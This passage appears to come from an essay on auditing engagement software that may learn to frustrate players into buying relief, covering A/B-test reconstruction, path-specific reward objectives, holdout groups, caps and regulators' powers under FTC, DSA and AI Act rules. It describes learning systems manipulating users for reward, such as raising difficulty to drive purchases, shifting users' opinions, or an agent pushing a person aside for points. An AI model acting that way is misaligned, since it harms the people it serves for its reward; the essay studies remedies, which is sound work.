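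Even a training reward that counts every day played equally can favor sales. Someone who has just bought a pack of extra moves may come back to use them, so the software could learn that frustrating people into a purchase improves retention. To test for this, the auditor has to remove the option to buy during training. But stuck players then have no way to get help, and the software may make rounds easier because that keeps them from leaving. To separate these explanations, she can train another version in which stuck players get the extra moves for free, as often as they would have bought them. If the rounds are also easier in that version, the payment probably made harder rounds worthwhile.

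Auditing is hardest when people do the selecting. If a team runs A/B tests and keeps whichever version earns more, no single piece of software has a reward that the auditor can edit. She needs records of every test, including the losing versions, so that she can choose the winners again without counting relief revenue.

Suppose the team compared a two-hour wait with a one-hour wait, then three hours with two, and four with three. The longer wait raised total income every time, so the game now has a four-hour wait. Without sales of skips, only the first change would have raised income. A team that ignored those sales would have stopped at two hours, so the other two hours depend on them. This reconstruction is less certain after the three-hour test, the first decision that would have gone the other way, because the team might then have tested something else.

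Staff may also choose a winning version for reasons they never write down. A manager might approve a version "for retention" after looking at a revenue chart. The auditor can interview the people involved and check how often the version that earned less won, but she can't rerun the decision to test what influenced it.

### What an audit could require

One remedy is to give difficulty and sales to separate teams, each with its own model. The difficulty model would receive no purchase data and no reward for purchases. Everitt and colleagues suggest a similar redesign for their recommender, which would be rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with her original opinions. Changing those opinions would then not increase its reward. A games company could reward its difficulty software for how long a separate model predicts people would play if no help were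 for sale.

Separate teams still report to the same managers, who may choose between versions of the difficulty model based on total income. The sales model could also learn to make its offers when players are most frustrated, though it could not cause the frustration.

The company could instead keep one system and change how it calculates reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose rewarding an agent only for effects that do not pass through a "delicate" part of the world, such as a person's beliefs. Their example is an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The redesigned agent calculates its reward as if nothing it did could move the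 person, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

Suppose a hard round in the puzzle game raises a player's chance of buying $1 of extra moves from 2 to 6 percent, but reduces later advertising income by 2 cents. Under an ordinary reward, the hard round scores 2 cents higher. A path-specific reward would hold the chance of a purchase at its default of 2 percent, so the hard round would score 2 cents lower.

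I think the company should apply this to the purchase rather than to the player's frustration, although frustration seems the more natural thing to protect. Frustration also makes people leave, which gives the software an incentive not to annoy them. Software that ignored all its effects would lose that incentive.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. The method slowed the change in readers' interests without noticeably reducing recommendation accuracy, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Interests still drifted, because in the simulation even random recommendations change what readers like. Removing an incentive does not remove side effects, and a level that the software makes hard for some other reason is just as frustrating. The method also requires a correct causal diagram and, for effects over several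 steps, assumptions that no experiment can fully check. Someone has to make the ethical choice of what counts as delicate.

A permanent holdout group would let the auditor keep checking after the first audit. The company would give a random 2 percent of players the no-sale version and report how their obstacles compared with everyone else's. This would cost the company money and require it to maintain two systems. The comparison would also be unreliable if players in the two groups competed with each other, since one group's purchases would affect the other's matches.

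A cap on obstacles is simpler. An audit could limit waits to one hour, or hard rounds to 45 percent, and outsiders could check the limit with test accounts. But the software might push everyone up to the cap, or switch to an obstacle the cap does not cover, such as the wait at a puzzle game's gates. A strict cap on difficulty would also frustrate players who enjoy hard games, so caps suit waits and interruptions better than puzzles.

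### Who can demand access

In the United States, the FTC can send a company a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena, if it has reason to believe the company holds material relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice. The company can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand, and the agency can ask a federal court to enforce it (FTC, 2025). Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the demands sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October were each more than 50 pages long. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). That investigation focuses on safety incidents, but Curi noted that the agency's authority also covers how companies charge for services.

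The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a study without suspecting any of them of breaking the law, as it did with seven chatbot companies in 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the agency often takes years to publish a report on such a study. If a company has never run a no-sale comparison, its documents will not contain the result, so the agency would need the code, the data and experts to run one.

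People who sue a company can demand records relevant to their claims through discovery. In federal court, they usually have to survive a motion to dismiss first by alleging facts that make the claim plausible, and those facts may exist only in the company's records. Many terms of service also send disputes to private arbitration, where customers generally have less right to documents. Even if customers get the records, the public may not see them, just as outsiders cannot check what Electronic Arts told the players who sued it.

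The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to unpublished data, but only from very large online platforms and search engines, which are designated services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers must be studying "systemic risk" in the EU or what companies do to reduce it, according to the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. Researchers have been able to apply since October 29, 2025, and the risks they can study include harm to mental health and to minors, according to the law firm RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026).

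Records of A/B tests would be especially useful to an auditor. Tech Policy Press pointed out that the draft rules listed such tests among the data researchers could request. But *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes significant legal, technical and organisational barriers to using the law. The law would also probably not cover an ordinary puzzle game, however popular, because a game that does not publish its users' content is not legally an online platform.

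The AI Act gives regulators stronger powers over a different set of companies. In July 2026, the European Union put the Commission's AI Office in sole charge of most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines. Under the act's *Article 75a*, the office can order a company to provide access to its system, explain it and keep relevant data. It can also inspect offices, question staff and appoint outside auditors. The office needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to open a formal investigation, but can use many of these powers before then.

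The AI Office would therefore usually oversee an assistant from a company that trains its own model. National authorities would usually oversee a companion app that rents another company's model, or a game with its own small learning algorithm. Either regulator can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act. The Act's most relevant rule for an obstacle-and-relief strategy is its ban on manipulation, which includes a requirement of significant harm. The Act's duties for high-risk systems are broader, but they would not normally apply to software that sets a game's difficulty. The same July amendments postponed most of those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).
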